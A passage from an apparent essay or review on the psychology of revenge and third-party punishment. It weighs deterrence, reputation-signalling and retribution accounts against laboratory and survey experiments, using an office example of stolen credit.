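In *Big Experimenter Is Watching You! Anonymity and Prosocial Behavior in the Laboratory*, Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2011) varied only whether the experimenters could identify the players. They found no significant effect on prosocial behaviour in any of the three common games they tested. This is little evidence against the deterrence account, because participants have nothing to gain by warning an experimenter who will never divide money with them. In Bolton and Zwick's game, the person worth deterring was the proposer, who learned of the rejection whether or not the experimenter did.

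Hiding the response from proposers is a more relevant test. Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir (1999) compared an ordinary ultimatum game with one in which proposers didn't find out how responders had reacted. Responders rejected many offers even when proposers would not find out, and more when they would. The researchers suggest that the extra rejections gave responders as a group a reputation for toughness, and they report that frequent rejection taught proposers to behave better. Proposers who learned of a rejection could still exploit somebody, as deterrence requires. But a group reputation benefits every responder, including those who never reject anything, so a responder who gives up money to reject an offer gets little of the benefit. The secret rejections also need an explanation, and Abbink and colleagues attribute them to people resisting unfairness for its own sake.

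In 2009 Yamagishi and co-workers removed even the damage to the proposer. People still rejected unfair offers when doing so cost only themselves and the proposer would never learn of it. That conflicts with the universal acceptance in Bolton and Zwick's third version, and it can't be deterrence or even punishment in the ordinary sense, because the proposer loses nothing. (Secret punishment that does hurt the offender, as in some trust games, raises different questions.)

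A defender of deterrence might reply that anger works best when it doesn't depend on who is watching. Someone who retaliates even when he thinks he is alone will never let an offence pass in front of a witness he failed to notice. This is a sensible argument about commitment, but it predicts little or no audience effect. Anyone who uses it to explain private rejections can't also cite Brown's humiliated bargainers as evidence that revenge is finely adjusted to its audience without saying which cues affect anger and which don't.

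### An observer who could be next

None of these experiments varied whether the observer could exploit the victim afterwards, though that would best separate deterrence from the alternatives. A new experiment could have an accomplice cheat every participant in front of a single silent observer. Half the participants would learn that the observer was their next partner and could cheat them too, and the rest would learn that they would never deal with the observer. A silent observer couldn't goad participants into retaliating, and since everyone would be watched, arousal from being watched should be about equal in both groups. If participants retaliated more in front of a future partner, that would be much better evidence for deterrence than anything Brown or Felson found.

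More retaliation in front of a future partner would still be imperfect evidence of deterrence, because people may care more about saving face with someone they are about to meet. The opposite result would be ambiguous too, because participants may want to cooperate with a future partner as well as warn them, and might hold back for fear of seeming quick to attack. The experimenter could reduce this second problem by using a next partner who can steal from the participant but has nothing to offer. Kurzban, DeScioli and O'Brien avoided the problem of wounded pride by studying punishers who had not been harmed.

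## Whether bystanders punish more when others are watching

If Priya's deskmate Lena punishes Tom more harshly because colleagues are watching, wounded pride can't be the reason, since Tom did nothing to Lena. But it is much less clear what Lena gains by punishing Tom at all than what a victim would gain.

### Announcing one's decision to the room

Kurzban, DeScioli and O'Brien (2007), in *Audience effects on moralistic punishment*, first produced a real offence for participants to judge. In the morning, 16 students at the University of Pennsylvania played a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player chose after seeing the first player's choice. The researchers picked a game in which both players could have had $25 by cooperating. The first player cooperated and got nothing, while the second defected and got $30.

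In the afternoon, 87 other students each received a record of this game and ten one-dollar bills. For every dollar they gave up, the defector would lose three. The researchers called this a deduction and avoided the word "punishment". Some students put their money into sealed envelopes and dropped one through the slot of a closed bin as they left, so nobody could find out how much each student had given. Others knew they would have to count out the money in front of an experimenter. A third group knew they would have to stand up and tell everyone in the session, 14 or 16 students and two experimenters, what the defector had done and how much they had spent to punish him.

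| | Nobody would know | The experimenter would know | Everyone in the room would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 31 | 26 | 30 |
| Share who punished | 42% | 65% | 67% |
| Average spending, out of $10 | $1.06 | $2.54 | $3.17 |
| Average spending by those who punished | about $2.50 | about $3.90 | about $4.80 |
| Average loss to the defector | $3.18 | $7.62 | $9.51 |

The defector gained $5 by defecting. Punishment at the anonymous rate would still have left him $1.82 better off than if he had cooperated, but punishment at either of the other rates would have left him worse off. At least in this game, bystanders punished enough to make defection unprofitable only when somebody would know what they had done.

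The differences in spending between the anonymous students and each of the other groups are unlikely to be due to chance. Replacing one experimenter with a roomful of people made no reliable further difference. The samples are small, though, so the rise from 42 to 65 percent, taken alone, is compatible with anything from no change to an increase of nearly fifty percentage points. Each condition also had only two sessions, and everyone in a session was in the same condition, so one unusually punitive group could have shifted the averages.

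The first experiment gave a weaker result. It used a trust game in which the trustor had passed up an even split of $20, and the trustee had then kept $39 and left him $1. Students had $7 to spend on punishing the trustee. Nine of 24 punished when nobody would know, and 9 of 19 when the experimenter would. The difference in spending was just short of statistical significance. Kurzban and colleagues then compared how many students had spent more than half their money, and this difference was significant even after they corrected for the other cutoffs they could have chosen. Running a second test after the first has fallen short is still not ideal. The researchers also suspected that some students didn't see the trustee's choice as a betrayal, so they changed the game for the second experiment and labelled the moves "cooperate" and "defect".

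None of the students in the second experiment wrote afterwards that they had punished because someone was watching. Independent raters found the observed students' comments slightly angrier than the anonymous students', at about 2.4 against 1.9 on a seven-point scale. If the students were honest, an audience made them a little angrier, and they punished out of anger without thinking about their reputations. That would fit the distinction between motive and function. But they may also have known why they punished and preferred not to admit it. At least one of them cared enough about appearances to announce a false outcome of the game to the room.

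### Did the students do what the researchers wanted?

Participants sometimes behave as they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. Kurzban and colleagues reply that each student saw only one condition. To produce the result deliberately, students would have had to guess what varied between the conditions, how much people in the other conditions punished, and which difference the researchers expected, and then spend their own money to bring it about. They add that if students punished to seem suitably punitive to the experimenter, this is the concern for reputation they set out to study.

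The point about guessing is convincing, but the point about reputation is a bigger concession than it seems. Someone given ten dollar bills and the record of a selfish act can easily conclude that the experimenter approves of punishing. If the experimenter had seemed to favour mercy, the observed students might have been more lenient than the anonymous ones. On this reading, people punish more in front of those who seem to want punishment, and we can't tell what they would do in front of people whose wishes they don't know. The students who had to address the room are weaker evidence than they could have been, because the experimenters were listening too.

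### Bystanders who expect nobody to notice

Some early experiments made third-party punishment look common. In 1986, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler found that 74 percent of participants gave up money to penalise someone who had divided a sum unfairly, but doing so also rewarded someone who had been fair. When other researchers separated the two in 2002, only 15 percent punished the unfair person, and about as many punished people who had been fair, according to Kurzban and colleagues. In a 2004 experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher, 14 of 22 third parties were willing to pay to punish selfish players in a dictator game, but players who gave nothing still came out ahead.

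In *Norm Enforcement*, Carpenter and Matthews let people in a public goods game pay to punish members of a different group, whose free-riding did them no harm. Kurzban and colleagues report that 90 percent never did so. Participants spent an average of about 10 cents on this kind of punishment, while earning about $16. Carpenter and Matthews conclude that indignation on behalf of others is real but perhaps rarer than earlier work had suggested.

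In all these studies, people receive money and a way to spend it on punishment, which may suggest to them that a decent person would punish. Pedersen, McAuliffe and McCullough tried to remove this suggestion in *The Unresponsive Avenger* (2018). In five experiments, they used insults and a measure of aggression instead of a money game. People insulted by a stranger became angry and punished him. People who saw a friend insulted did the same to a lesser degree. Those who saw a stranger insulted became mildly angry and, in four of the five experiments, did not punish. In the fifth they did, but the researchers note that these participants may have wanted to avoid other bystanders' disapproval. That explanation fits Kurzban's result well. The experiments also suggest that anger on a stranger's behalf is usually too weak to make people punish, and that concern about what others think may give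 them a further reason to do so.

However, 42 percent gave up money to punish even when they did so in a sealed envelope. They spent little, but they would have spent nothing if people punished only because others were watching.

### Why victims and bystanders might differ

Kurzban and colleagues compared their results with Bolton and Zwick's ultimatum game, in which hiding rejections from the experimenter seemed to change little. They inferred that an audience matters more to bystanders than to victims. In their view, victims' wish to punish can outweigh their wish for money whether or not anyone is watching, while bystanders' wish to punish is weak and depends on being seen. They tentatively suggest that victims' wish to punish evolved through repeated dealings with the same individuals, and bystanders' through its effects on reputation.

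If this is right, we can't explain both revenge and third-party punishment as warnings to onlookers, because an audience should then matter for both. The inequality given earlier can still predict that bystanders will be more sensitive to an audience than victims. A victim who will meet the offender again can gain from punishing him even if nobody is watching. A bystander he has never harmed gains less from his improved behavior, so most of her benefit must come from observers. But the inequality predicts special deterrence for victims and, for bystanders, only some benefit from being seen, which need not be deterrence.

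The contrast is less sharp outside the laboratory. Raihani and Bshary observe that third-party punishment looks puzzling largely because researchers assume the punisher will never deal with the offender again. Lena will still work with Tom after Priya leaves, and he may present Lena's analysis next.

The two experiments also differed in what the wrongdoer could learn. Bolton and Zwick's proposers always learned of a rejection, so the victims always had an audience in the person who had wronged them. Kurzban's defector could not learn who had punished him, because the researchers averaged everyone's deductions, so the anonymous bystanders had no audience. This difference might explain why anonymity mattered more in one experiment than in the other, even if victims and bystanders have much the same psychology.

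### Looking dangerous and looking trustworthy

One popular account, which Krasnow (2016) calls the social-benefits hypothesis, is that third parties punish fellow group members to keep them contributing to the group, even if the punishers themselves gain nothing and lose a great deal. Krasnow doubts its assumptions about human evolution. Audience effects are also a problem for the hypothesis, because punishing Tom helps the office equally whether or not anyone knows that Lena did it.

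If punishers do benefit from being seen, they might do so in several ways. *Signaling When Nobody Is Watching*, by Jordan and Rand, includes appearing kind to others and appearing ready to retaliate. Of these two, only appearing ready to retaliate is deterrence. Colleagues who see Lena punish Tom for taking credit for Priya's work may infer that she would do worse to anyone who stole hers. They may also infer that someone who objects to stealing credit is unlikely to steal it herself, which would make them keener to work with her.

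This second inference could fail, because a dishonest colleague could also punish Tom to look honest. *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) gives a mathematical model of why he might not benefit from doing so. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the trust of one's colleagues is worth 5. Lena means to stay for years and gains from an office where people don't cheat, so punishing Tom leaves her only 3 worse off before counting that trust. A colleague who plans to take what he can and leave has no use for an honest office, and punishing Tom would leave him 7 worse off. With the trust included, Lena gains 2 by punishing and he would lose 2, so only people like Lena do it, and those who see it are right to trust them. Some of Lena's advantage comes from discouraging Tom. In this model, deterrence helps to make the signal reliable,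 so the two accounts can both be true.

Bystanders who punish to deter should do so mainly in front of people who might harm them, while those who punish to look trustworthy should do so in front of people who are deciding whom to rely on. Punishment can last as a signal of trustworthiness only if punishers really are more trustworthy than other people, but it works equally well as a threat whether or not they are. People who want to be trusted should also punish less when they have a better way to look trustworthy, such as helping the victim. For someone who wants to deter, helping the victim is a poor substitute for punishment because it frightens nobody.

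The evidence so far suggests that punishing signals trustworthiness. Barclay found in 2006 that people trust punishers more, and Nelissen found in 2008 that the effect on a punisher's reputation depends on how much she paid to punish. In experiments by Jordan and colleagues, people entrusted more to third-party punishers, and those punishers then acted in a more trustworthy way. When potential punishers could also help, they punished less often, and punishing became a weaker sign of trustworthiness.

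Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022) ran a larger test online, reported in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners in an experimental game*. A dictator divided 50 cents, either equally or 45 to 5. A third party, who also had 50 cents, could then pay to punish an unfair dictator, and each cent she spent removed one cent from the dictator. In other groups she could pay to help the receiver instead. Afterwards, she might be the trustee in a trust game with a fourth player, who in some groups knew what she had done.

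Third parties spent more when the fourth player would know, on punishing as well as on helping. It is hard to see this as deterrence. The fourth player could decline to send money, but he couldn't take anything from the third party, so she had little reason to frighten him and good reason to seem reliable. A defender of deterrence could reply that people respond to being watched without working out what the watcher is able to do to them. That may be true, but then the audience effect in Kurzban's experiments is no better evidence for deterrence than for anything else that observers make worthwhile. (About a third of the third parties also misunderstood some part of the incentives, although leaving them out didn't substantially change the result.)

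### When punishing drives partners away

Being seen to punish doesn't always benefit the punisher. Batistoni and colleagues let some of the fourth players choose between two third parties. These players chose the more generous one 63 times out of 65 when the two had spent different amounts on helping, but the more punitive one only 36 times out of 56 when the two had spent different amounts on punishing. They were right to give more weight to helping, because people who refused to help were less trustworthy in the trust game than those who refused to punish. Observers also can't be sure whether a punisher cares about fairness or enjoys hurting people.

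Dhaliwal and co-workers (2021) also found, across 24 studies with 21,296 participants, that people who compensated a victim gained more in reputation and were more attractive as partners than those who punished the offender. The settings ranged from economic games to injustice at work. Even participants who preferred to punish wanted partners who compensated. *Why we don't always punish* suggests that punishers may appeal to someone looking for a partner who will return a favour but not to someone hoping for generosity, because punishment can seem spiteful. According to Batistoni and colleagues, people sometimes prefer a punisher to a compensator when they are choosing a leader who needs to be tough.

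Arai (2022), in *Motivational systems in dyadic cooperation are designed for reputation-based partner choice*, found that people playing economic games cooperated more and punished less when there were signs that they were competing for partners. One study measured how many alternatives participants thought their potential partners had. Another varied group membership and anonymity, so that some participants had reason to think a potential partner was evaluating them. A third study confirmed that punishing damages a person's reputation as a cooperator and makes it harder to attract partners, which could explain why people competing for partners punish less.

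Batistoni and colleagues found no such reduction. Third parties spent about as much on punishment when the fourth player could choose between them as when he merely knew what they had done, although the prospect of being chosen raised spending on punishment less than spending on help. The findings may differ because Arai studied cooperation between two people, where the punisher is the one who was cheated, while Batistoni and colleagues studied punishers with no grievance of their own. They argue that observers are quicker to see vengefulness in a victim's punishment than in a bystander's. *When is it appropriate to reprimand a norm violation?* (Eriksson, Andersson and Strimling, 2017) points out that studies using economic games typically find no gain in reputation for people who punish selfish members of their own group. This might have the same explanation, since those punishers have usually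 lost money to the free-rider themselves.

Arai's results support the earlier concern that victims may hold back in front of a possible partner for fear of seeming quick to attack.

### Punishing people who may not deserve it

If onlookers reward punishment, people might punish even when they doubt it is right. Jordan and Kteily (2024), in *Punitive but Discerning*, examined this in eight studies with 15,472 Americans. In some studies, Democrats read a news article about allegations against a biologist, and Republicans read one about a dean who might have discriminated against men. Participants could give 30 cents to a group trying to hold the person accountable. Another player, usually from the participant's own party, would later decide how much of $1 to share with the participant. In the public conditions, this player would first see the article and learn whether the participant had donated.

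More participants punished when the other player would know, even when the case was doubtful and even among people who questioned whether punishing was moral. The other player could again choose to share money with participants but had no reason to fear them, since they could do nothing to a player who kept the whole dollar. The result is therefore much easier to explain by a wish for approval than by deterrence, and it also conflicts with pure retribution.

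However, making punishment public increased it at least as much in clear cases as in doubtful ones, so an audience did not make people less discriminating. Participants also expected punishers to look better when the offender more clearly deserved it. In the supplement to *Punitive but discerning*, the clarity of the case affected the punisher's expected reputation more than how ideological the observer was, by more than twice as much among Republicans and about a third more among Democrats.

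In four earlier studies, reported in *How Reputation Does (and Does Not) Drive People to Punish Without Looking*, Jordan and Kteily (2023) asked people whether they would sign punitive petitions on politicised issues. Participants could first read articles that opposed the petition. Evaluators from the same party preferred signatories who had read the articles. When evaluators could see who had read them, more people did so, and the number who signed without reading did not rise. This suggests that participants wanted to look fair, since someone who wanted to frighten others might do well to seem quick to punish and hard to talk out of it.

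## Whether people punish more when they expect to meet the offender again

People may punish more in front of an audience because they want approval, so a cleaner test of deterrence is whether they punish more when they expect to deal with the offender again. If revenge is calibrated to deter, Priya should be more willing to punish Tom if she is staying in her job than if she is leaving.

But if she stays, she may also need his help, since he may be the only person who understands the billing database, and he may stop answering her questions after a bad rating. The expected number of later meetings, *w*/(1 − *w*) in the earlier inequality, multiplies what she could lose as well as what she could gain. With the figures used there, she gains 3 units at each later meeting if Tom understands the lesson. Suppose there is also a one in five chance that punishing him loses her his help for good.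 If his help is worth 10 units a meeting, her average loss is 2 units a meeting, which is less than the gain, so a longer future favours revenge. The average loss rises to 4 units if his help is worth 20, and a longer future then makes revenge a worse idea.

The deterrence account therefore predicts that we punish people more if they are likely to harm us again, and less if we want to keep a relationship with them. It makes no firm prediction about people we only expect to see again, unless the experimenter holds constant how valuable they are to us.

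### Forgiving people worth keeping

McCullough and colleagues think that the main drawback of revenge is often the risk of turning a friend into an enemy, and that forgiveness evolved to limit that risk. In their model, a victim estimates how likely the offender is to harm her again (the exploitation risk) and how much she can still expect to gain from him (the relationship value). She can then put up with the harm, avoid the offender, take revenge, or forgive him. Putting up with the harm makes sense if doing anything about it would be more trouble than it is worth, and avoidance makes sense if the offender has little to offer and revenge is unlikely to work.

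Someone who forgives, in this sense, lets the offender know that he did damage and that good relations depend on his not doing it again. She is trying to raise his intrinsic ratio, the weight he gives to her welfare even when she can't check on him. Someone who keeps quiet because the offender is too strong to challenge has not forgiven him.

If victims respond to the risk of being exploited again, evidence that the offender won't repeat the harm should make them less vengeful. Leniency toward accidental harm can't show this, because people who punish according to what offenders deserve would also be lenient. A more telling finding, from McCullough and colleagues, is that admitting guilt can make forgiveness less likely if the offender shows no remorse and offers no compensation. Such a confession mainly confirms that the offender meant to do the harm and might do it again.

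One study of relationship value followed people for 100 days after somebody had harmed them. Those who saw more value in the relationship forgave faster, even after the researchers allowed for closeness, commitment, the painfulness of the offence and any apology. But one item on the questionnaire asked whether victims had been thinking about what they still liked about the relationship. Such thoughts may be part of forgiving someone rather than a cause of it.

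*The Neural Systems of Forgiveness* describes a test of both estimates among more than 350 students in romantic relationships. One measure of forgiveness used imaginary betrayals, and the other asked about the worst thing the partner had done in the past three months. On both measures, students were less forgiving if they thought their partner was likely to exploit them, and this risk combined with relationship value as the model predicts. These findings are correlational, but *Experimental evidence that apologies promote forgiveness by communicating relationship value* (2021) reports experiments showing that apologies work partly by changing how much victims value the relationship. It adds that researchers had not yet found equally clear causal evidence for exploitation risk, the part of the model most important to the case for deterrence.

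McCullough and colleagues accept that if two relationships are equally valuable, well-judged revenge may make more sense in the one with more encounters ahead. They also expect forgiveness to be rarer where relationships are short-lived, but knew of no data on this.

### Punishing criminals or reforming them

In *To punish or repair?*, Petersen, Sell and colleagues (2012) applied the same reasoning to attitudes toward criminals. They proposed that the seriousness of a crime determines how strongly people want to respond, while the criminal's value as a future associate determines whether they want to punish him or reform him. They asked 4,116 Danish students aged 15 to 21 about a robbery with assault, an act of vandalism and a rape. Every measure ran from 0 to 1, so a coefficient of 0.38 means that going from the lowest to the highest rating on one measure was associated with a change of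 38 percent of the scale on the other.

| | Robbery | Vandalism | Rape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of thinking him unlikely to reoffend on preferring reform | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Effect of seriousness on preferring reform | −0.04 (not reliable) | −0.14 | −0.08 (not reliable) |
| Effect of seriousness on the severity wanted | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Effect of thinking him unlikely to reoffend on the severity wanted | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.09 |

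In the vandalism case, some students read that the vandal had three similar prior offences and others that he had none. A clean record raised his rating as someone unlikely to reoffend by 0.52, but lowered the perceived seriousness of the crime by only 0.04. In the rape case, the offender was either a young man doing his military service or a young man of immigrant background. The students most hostile to immigrants thought the soldier was less likely to reoffend, which accounted for their greater willingness to reform him. Prejudice can evidently affect people's estimates of who is worth keeping.

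In a second study, 138 American students read about a knife attack. Some read that the attacker managed an auto parts store, had never caused trouble before and had apologised with deep remorse. Students who thought the attacker could become a productive member of society were much more likely to choose rehabilitation over prison. The estimated odds of choosing rehabilitation were about twelve times higher at the top of the scale measuring this belief than at the bottom, but with so few students the true figure could be very different.

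These results are good evidence that people care about a criminal's future as well as his crime, but weaker evidence about revenge, because none of the respondents was a victim or expected to meet these men. Petersen and colleagues suggest that people think about crime as if they still lived in small groups, where they would have met the offenders. In the Danish study, a criminal's value as an associate was only the judgement that he wouldn't offend again, so risk and value were the same measure. If people set punishments to deter, those who expected another crime should have wanted a considerably harsher sentence. They did want a harsher one, but Petersen and colleagues call the effect in the robbery case remarkably small. The severity of the sentence mostly followed the seriousness of the crime, as it also would if people cared only about what the criminal deserved.

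### Punishing a partner and then cooperating

In Krasnow and colleagues' experiments, the punishers had lost money themselves and would deal with the offender again. The researchers wanted to know whether people punish to protect themselves or to uphold the norms of their group. They had 93 students in one study and 119 in another play trust games over a computer network. Each student played two rounds with each of four partners, all of whom were actually simulated by a computer program.

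In the first study, a student who chose not to trust her partner could expect $1.20. If she trusted him and he cooperated, they got $1.50 each. If he defected, she got $0.90 and he got $1.80. She could then pay $0.30 to take $1.20 from him, which left them with $0.60 each. In the second round they swapped roles, and he decided whether to trust her. A program played the partner. It defected in half of the first rounds in which the student trusted it, and always trusted her in the second.

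Before each game in the first study, the student saw how often her partner had said he would cheat other people, given four imaginary opportunities. In the second study, she instead saw how he had behaved in two prisoner's dilemmas, one against her and one against somebody else.

Students punished 47 percent of defectors in the first study and 64 percent in the second. A partner's record of cheating others had no detectable effect on whether they punished him, although in the first study it made them less willing to trust him. When a defector trusted them in the second round, they were more likely to repay his trust if they had punished him than if they had not. The odds were 12.6 times higher in the first study and 11.0 times higher in the second. They were about as likely to cooperate with a defector they had punished as with a partner who had been fair from the start.

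Krasnow and colleagues conclude that people punish to bargain for better treatment. They also infer, from who cooperated with whom, that people don't waste effort reforming defectors who endanger only others. But every partner had exactly one more round to play with the student, so the experiment never varied the chance of meeting again, and no defector threatened only other people.

Retribution could produce the same pattern. A student who let the first defection pass could still get even in the second round, at a profit, by keeping the money her partner had trusted her with. A student who had already punished him had no grievance left. The students may also have differed in what they cared about. Someone who cares only about money will neither pay to punish nor repay trust, while someone who cares about fairness may well do both. The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people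 punish to uphold group norms, but they don't favour deterrence over retribution.

One finding counts slightly against deterrence. Some partners in the second study had already cheated the student in the prisoner's dilemma, and students trusted these partners less, presumably because they expected to be cheated again. But when such a partner defected in the trust game, students were no more likely to punish him than a partner who had not cheated them before. Perhaps they thought punishment would not change such a partner, or perhaps they gave little thought to the future because so little depended on it. Punishing cost 15 points, worth five cents, and a punished partner had no chance to cheat in the same way again.

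### Bystanders who could be next

If Lena sees Tom steal from Priya, she learns something about how he might treat her. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit*, tested whether this is why bystanders punish. In their first study, 119 participants considered a "dictator" who divided $10 between himself and a recipient. For each possible division, they decided how much of $5 they would spend to punish him. They also guessed when he would choose money for himself over money for the recipient, and when he would choose it over money for the participant, and earned $0.25 for each correct guess.

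When the dictator gave the recipient nothing, 55 percent of participants were willing to punish him. Participants expected the dictator to value them about as little as he valued the recipient. They were largely right, since dictators who gave less to one person also tended to value the other less. Those who expected worse treatment for themselves punished more. But participants' expectations for themselves and for the recipient were so similar that the researchers couldn't tell which led them to punish.

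A second study, with 395 people online, separated the effect of how the punishers themselves were treated from the effect of how others were treated. A dictator divided a dollar with each of several players, giving each either 50 cents or 10. Some punishers learned how he had treated one or two other people but not how he had treated them, and they punished him more when he had been stingy to those people. Other punishers learned both how he had treated them and how he had treated somebody else. In that group, their own treatment explained about 19 percent of the variation in punishment, while the other person's treatment explained less than 3 percent, which was too little to distinguish from chance.

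Krasnow and colleagues point out that this result doesn't fit the idea that people punish to display their fairness. People whom the dictator had treated well could have shown their impartiality by punishing him on someone else's behalf, and few did. But punishers who had received only 10 cents were victims as well as bystanders, and victims who want payback and don't care about the future would also give more weight to their own loss than to a stranger's. Everyone also played anonymously and only once, so nobody was in danger of further mistreatment by the dictator. The experiment tested whether people punish those who have shown them little regard, which is only part of what deterrence predicts.

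### A cheat who leaves town

The most direct test of future contact found no effect. O'Gorman, Wilson and Miller (2005), in *Altruistic punishing and helping differ in sensitivity to relatedness*, asked 470 students to imagine belonging to a ten-person investment club whose members had each agreed to put in $1,000. In the scenario, the investments tripled in value, and the student then discovered that the member who kept the books had put in only $200 and falsified the records. This gave him $2,160 more than he deserved and left every other member $240 short.

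The other members were cousins, friends or strangers, depending on the version. In one version, everyone stayed in the same town. In another, the student was about to move away, while the cheat would go on seeing the other members. In a third, the cheat was moving away. The version in which the student leaves is especially useful because the cheat is still a danger to the group but no longer to the student, who is deciding whether to punish him.

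Students were angry (averaging 7.4 on a scale from 1 to 9) and fairly keen to punish (6.1). None of the answers differed reliably between versions. O'Gorman and colleagues had expected large differences. Surprised, they ran a second experiment with 406 students, in which the club only broke even and the cheat stole $200. Average anger fell to 6.4 and the desire to punish to 5.4. Again, whether the cheat was staying or leaving made no detectable difference.

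Some students in the second experiment read a different story, in which a member needed money for emergency medical bills. Whether these students expected to meet the offender again did affect their responses.

| Member who needs help | Likely to meet again | Unlikely to meet again |
|---|---|---|
| Cousin: willingness to help (1 to 9) | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| Stranger: willingness to help (1 to 9) | 7.1 | 4.8 |
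| Cousin: amount offered | $769 | $896 |
| Stranger: amount offered | $434 | $176 |

Sympathy also fell when people were unlikely to meet again. The chance of meeting again had no reliable effect on the amount offered overall, but offers to cousins varied so widely that the variation could easily have hidden the difference in offers to strangers.

One objection to these experiments is that the most common anger rating in the first was the maximum of 9, so some students could not express more anger if the cheat was staying. This can't be the whole explanation, because the desire to punish was well below the maximum in both experiments, and anger in the second fell from 6.7 to 5.9 when another member suggested going to a small claims court.

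The students were also only imagining what they would do, so they had no need to reserve punishment for occasions when it would benefit them. But the help was imaginary too, and they were much more selective about giving it. The samples were large enough that they would almost certainly have revealed an effect on the desire to punish as big as the effect on willingness to help, which was a little over one point on the scale.

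The question about money is much less informative because the answers varied so widely. In the first experiment, students said they would pay an average of $421 to punish the cheat, with a standard deviation of $2,140. The average could have doubled from one version to another without the difference being statistically significant. The experiments are therefore fairly convincing evidence that future contact has little effect on how much people want to punish an imaginary cheat, but they provide almost no evidence about how much people would pay to do it.

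A defender of deterrence might say that the two sides of the prediction cancelled out, since a cheat who stays is both more dangerous and more worth making up with. That may be true of a cousin. It is less plausible for a stranger who has just robbed the club, and the two effects would have to cancel for cousins, friends and strangers alike. (With only about fifty students in each of the nine groups, however, the first experiment could have missed a modest effect that was confined to strangers.)

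In a commentary published with McCullough and colleagues' paper, Aureli and Schaffner offer another defence. They argue that people don't need to calculate the future value of a relationship, because their feelings toward someone already sum up their past dealings with that person. News that a cheat is moving away would then leave anger much as it was. This is a reasonable account of anger, but it doesn't explain why the same kind of news changed students' sympathy. O'Gorman and colleagues favour the explanation that people regard some rules as unconditional. On this view, people think the rule against stealing applies even when the victim is about to leave town, whereas they regard charity as praiseworthy but optional. If they are right, people punish theft much as a retributivist would, at least in imagined cases.

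### Fixed groups and final rounds

Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment*, used public goods games played for real money to compare ten groups that stayed together with eighteen groups whose members changed at random every round. Players could punish each other in ten of their twenty rounds. Reshuffling made players less likely to meet the same free-rider again. In a session with six groups of four, the chance of being grouped with that person in the next round was about 13 percent, compared with 100 percent in a fixed group.

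People punish free-riders under both arrangements. McCullough and colleagues report similar results from a 2002 experiment in which punishers could not expect to benefit from improving their current group. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* concludes from experiments of both kinds that people often punish defectors at a cost to themselves. Punishment therefore does not require future contact, but future contact might still increase it. Comparing total spending on punishment would not show whether it does, because fixed groups may cooperate better and so have fewer free-riders to punish. Their members might then spend less even if they responded more harshly to each offence. The relevant comparison is how much people spend on punishing the same shortfall in contributions.

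The final round is a simpler test. Once players know the game is ending, punishing can no longer bring them any return from the group, so people who punish only for future gain should stop. McCullough and colleagues cite several experiments in which punishment did not decline toward the end. They use this finding to argue against the theory that people punish altruistically, to make the offender treat his future partners better. The finding is an equal problem for the idea that people consciously punish to deter, and McCullough and colleagues accept that their argument also applies to other theories of misfiring. They say their own theory does not require revenge to disappear when there is no chance of another meeting.

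But if a theory allows for punishment in the last round, the evidence for it has to come from people punishing more in earlier rounds, and these experiments don't seem to show that they do. However, punishing in the last round is safer as well as less useful, because the offender can't take revenge later. Punishment could stay steady to the end because these two changes cancel out.

Retaliation against punishers can destroy the benefits of punishment even in groups that stay together. Nikiforakis repeated Fehr and Gächter's design but allowed players to punish those who had punished them. Contributions declined steadily in both fixed and reshuffled groups, about as fast as when nobody could punish. If people expect offenders to retaliate, expecting to meet them again is not clearly a reason to punish them.

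Raihani and Bshary also question whether punishment makes free-riders contribute more. Several studies found that punished free-riders contributed more in the next round, but these studies did not control for how much the rest of the group contributed. Many people give more when others do, so a free-rider in a generous group might have raised his contribution without being punished.

### Partners who can't easily leave

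*Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* (2022) measured something close to the chance of meeting again. People played two rounds of a trust game and were asked how easily others around them could find new partners. Among those who trusted in the first round and whose partner defected, 44 percent paid to punish the defection. People who thought that others had few opportunities to switch partners paid more.

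This is what we would expect if people punish to improve relationships that are likely to last. A partner with nowhere else to go will still be there to behave better, and is less likely to leave if punished. Unlike O'Gorman's students, these players were spending something of value. However, the experimenters did not assign the players' beliefs. Someone who grew up in a small town may believe that people rarely change partners, and may also have learned there to punish cheats, but not punish them because of that belief.

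The punishment also failed to improve the offenders' behavior, as deterrence requires. Players whose partners punished them for returning 40 percent or less of what they received did not trust their partners with more in the second round. They were more likely to punish in turn, and they returned less than before. The drop was largest among those who had returned 40 percent. These players had left their partners with a profit and may not have thought they had done anything wrong.

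## When revenge satisfies the person who takes it

An avenger may feel satisfied even if her revenge makes the offender behave worse. That satisfaction could show what she was after, just as feeling full is a fair guide to having eaten enough. If revenge is for deterrence, victims should feel satisfied when the offender seems to have learned his lesson, and go on wanting revenge when he doesn't. McCullough (2015), in *What Does Revenge Want?*, describes revenge as an itch and hopes that institutions will find other ways to scratch it once we understand that its aim is deterrence.

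### Suffering and understanding

Suppose Tom has wronged Priya, and his trousers split while he is presenting her analysis to the board, a mishap much like one in In-Mind's *When does revenge taste sweet?* Priya didn't cause the split, and Tom doesn't connect it with what he did to her. According to the comparative suffering hypothesis, she should still be satisfied, because she wants him to suffer as she did, even if only by chance. According to the understanding hypothesis, his embarrassment isn't enough, because revenge can satisfy her only if Tom understands that it is a response to what he did.

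The first hypothesis is close to simple retribution. The second concerns *u* in the earlier inequality, the probability that the offender understands the punishment. He must understand it to be deterred, but he may understand it and still carry on.

*What makes revenge satisfactory* (Gollwitzer and Denzler, 2009) tested both hypotheses in one laboratory experiment. The offender suffered either through the participant's revenge or through bad luck, and either did or didn't signal that he understood why. Participants then did a lexical decision task, in which people see strings of letters and decide as fast as they can whether each is a real word. People recognise a word sooner if related ideas are already active in their minds. *How goal fulfillment decreases aggression* (Denzler, 2008) explains that people may keep ideas related to a goal active until they reach it, and then suppress them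 so that they can get on with something else. Someone who still wants revenge should therefore recognise aggressive words faster, relative to other words, than someone who has finished with it.

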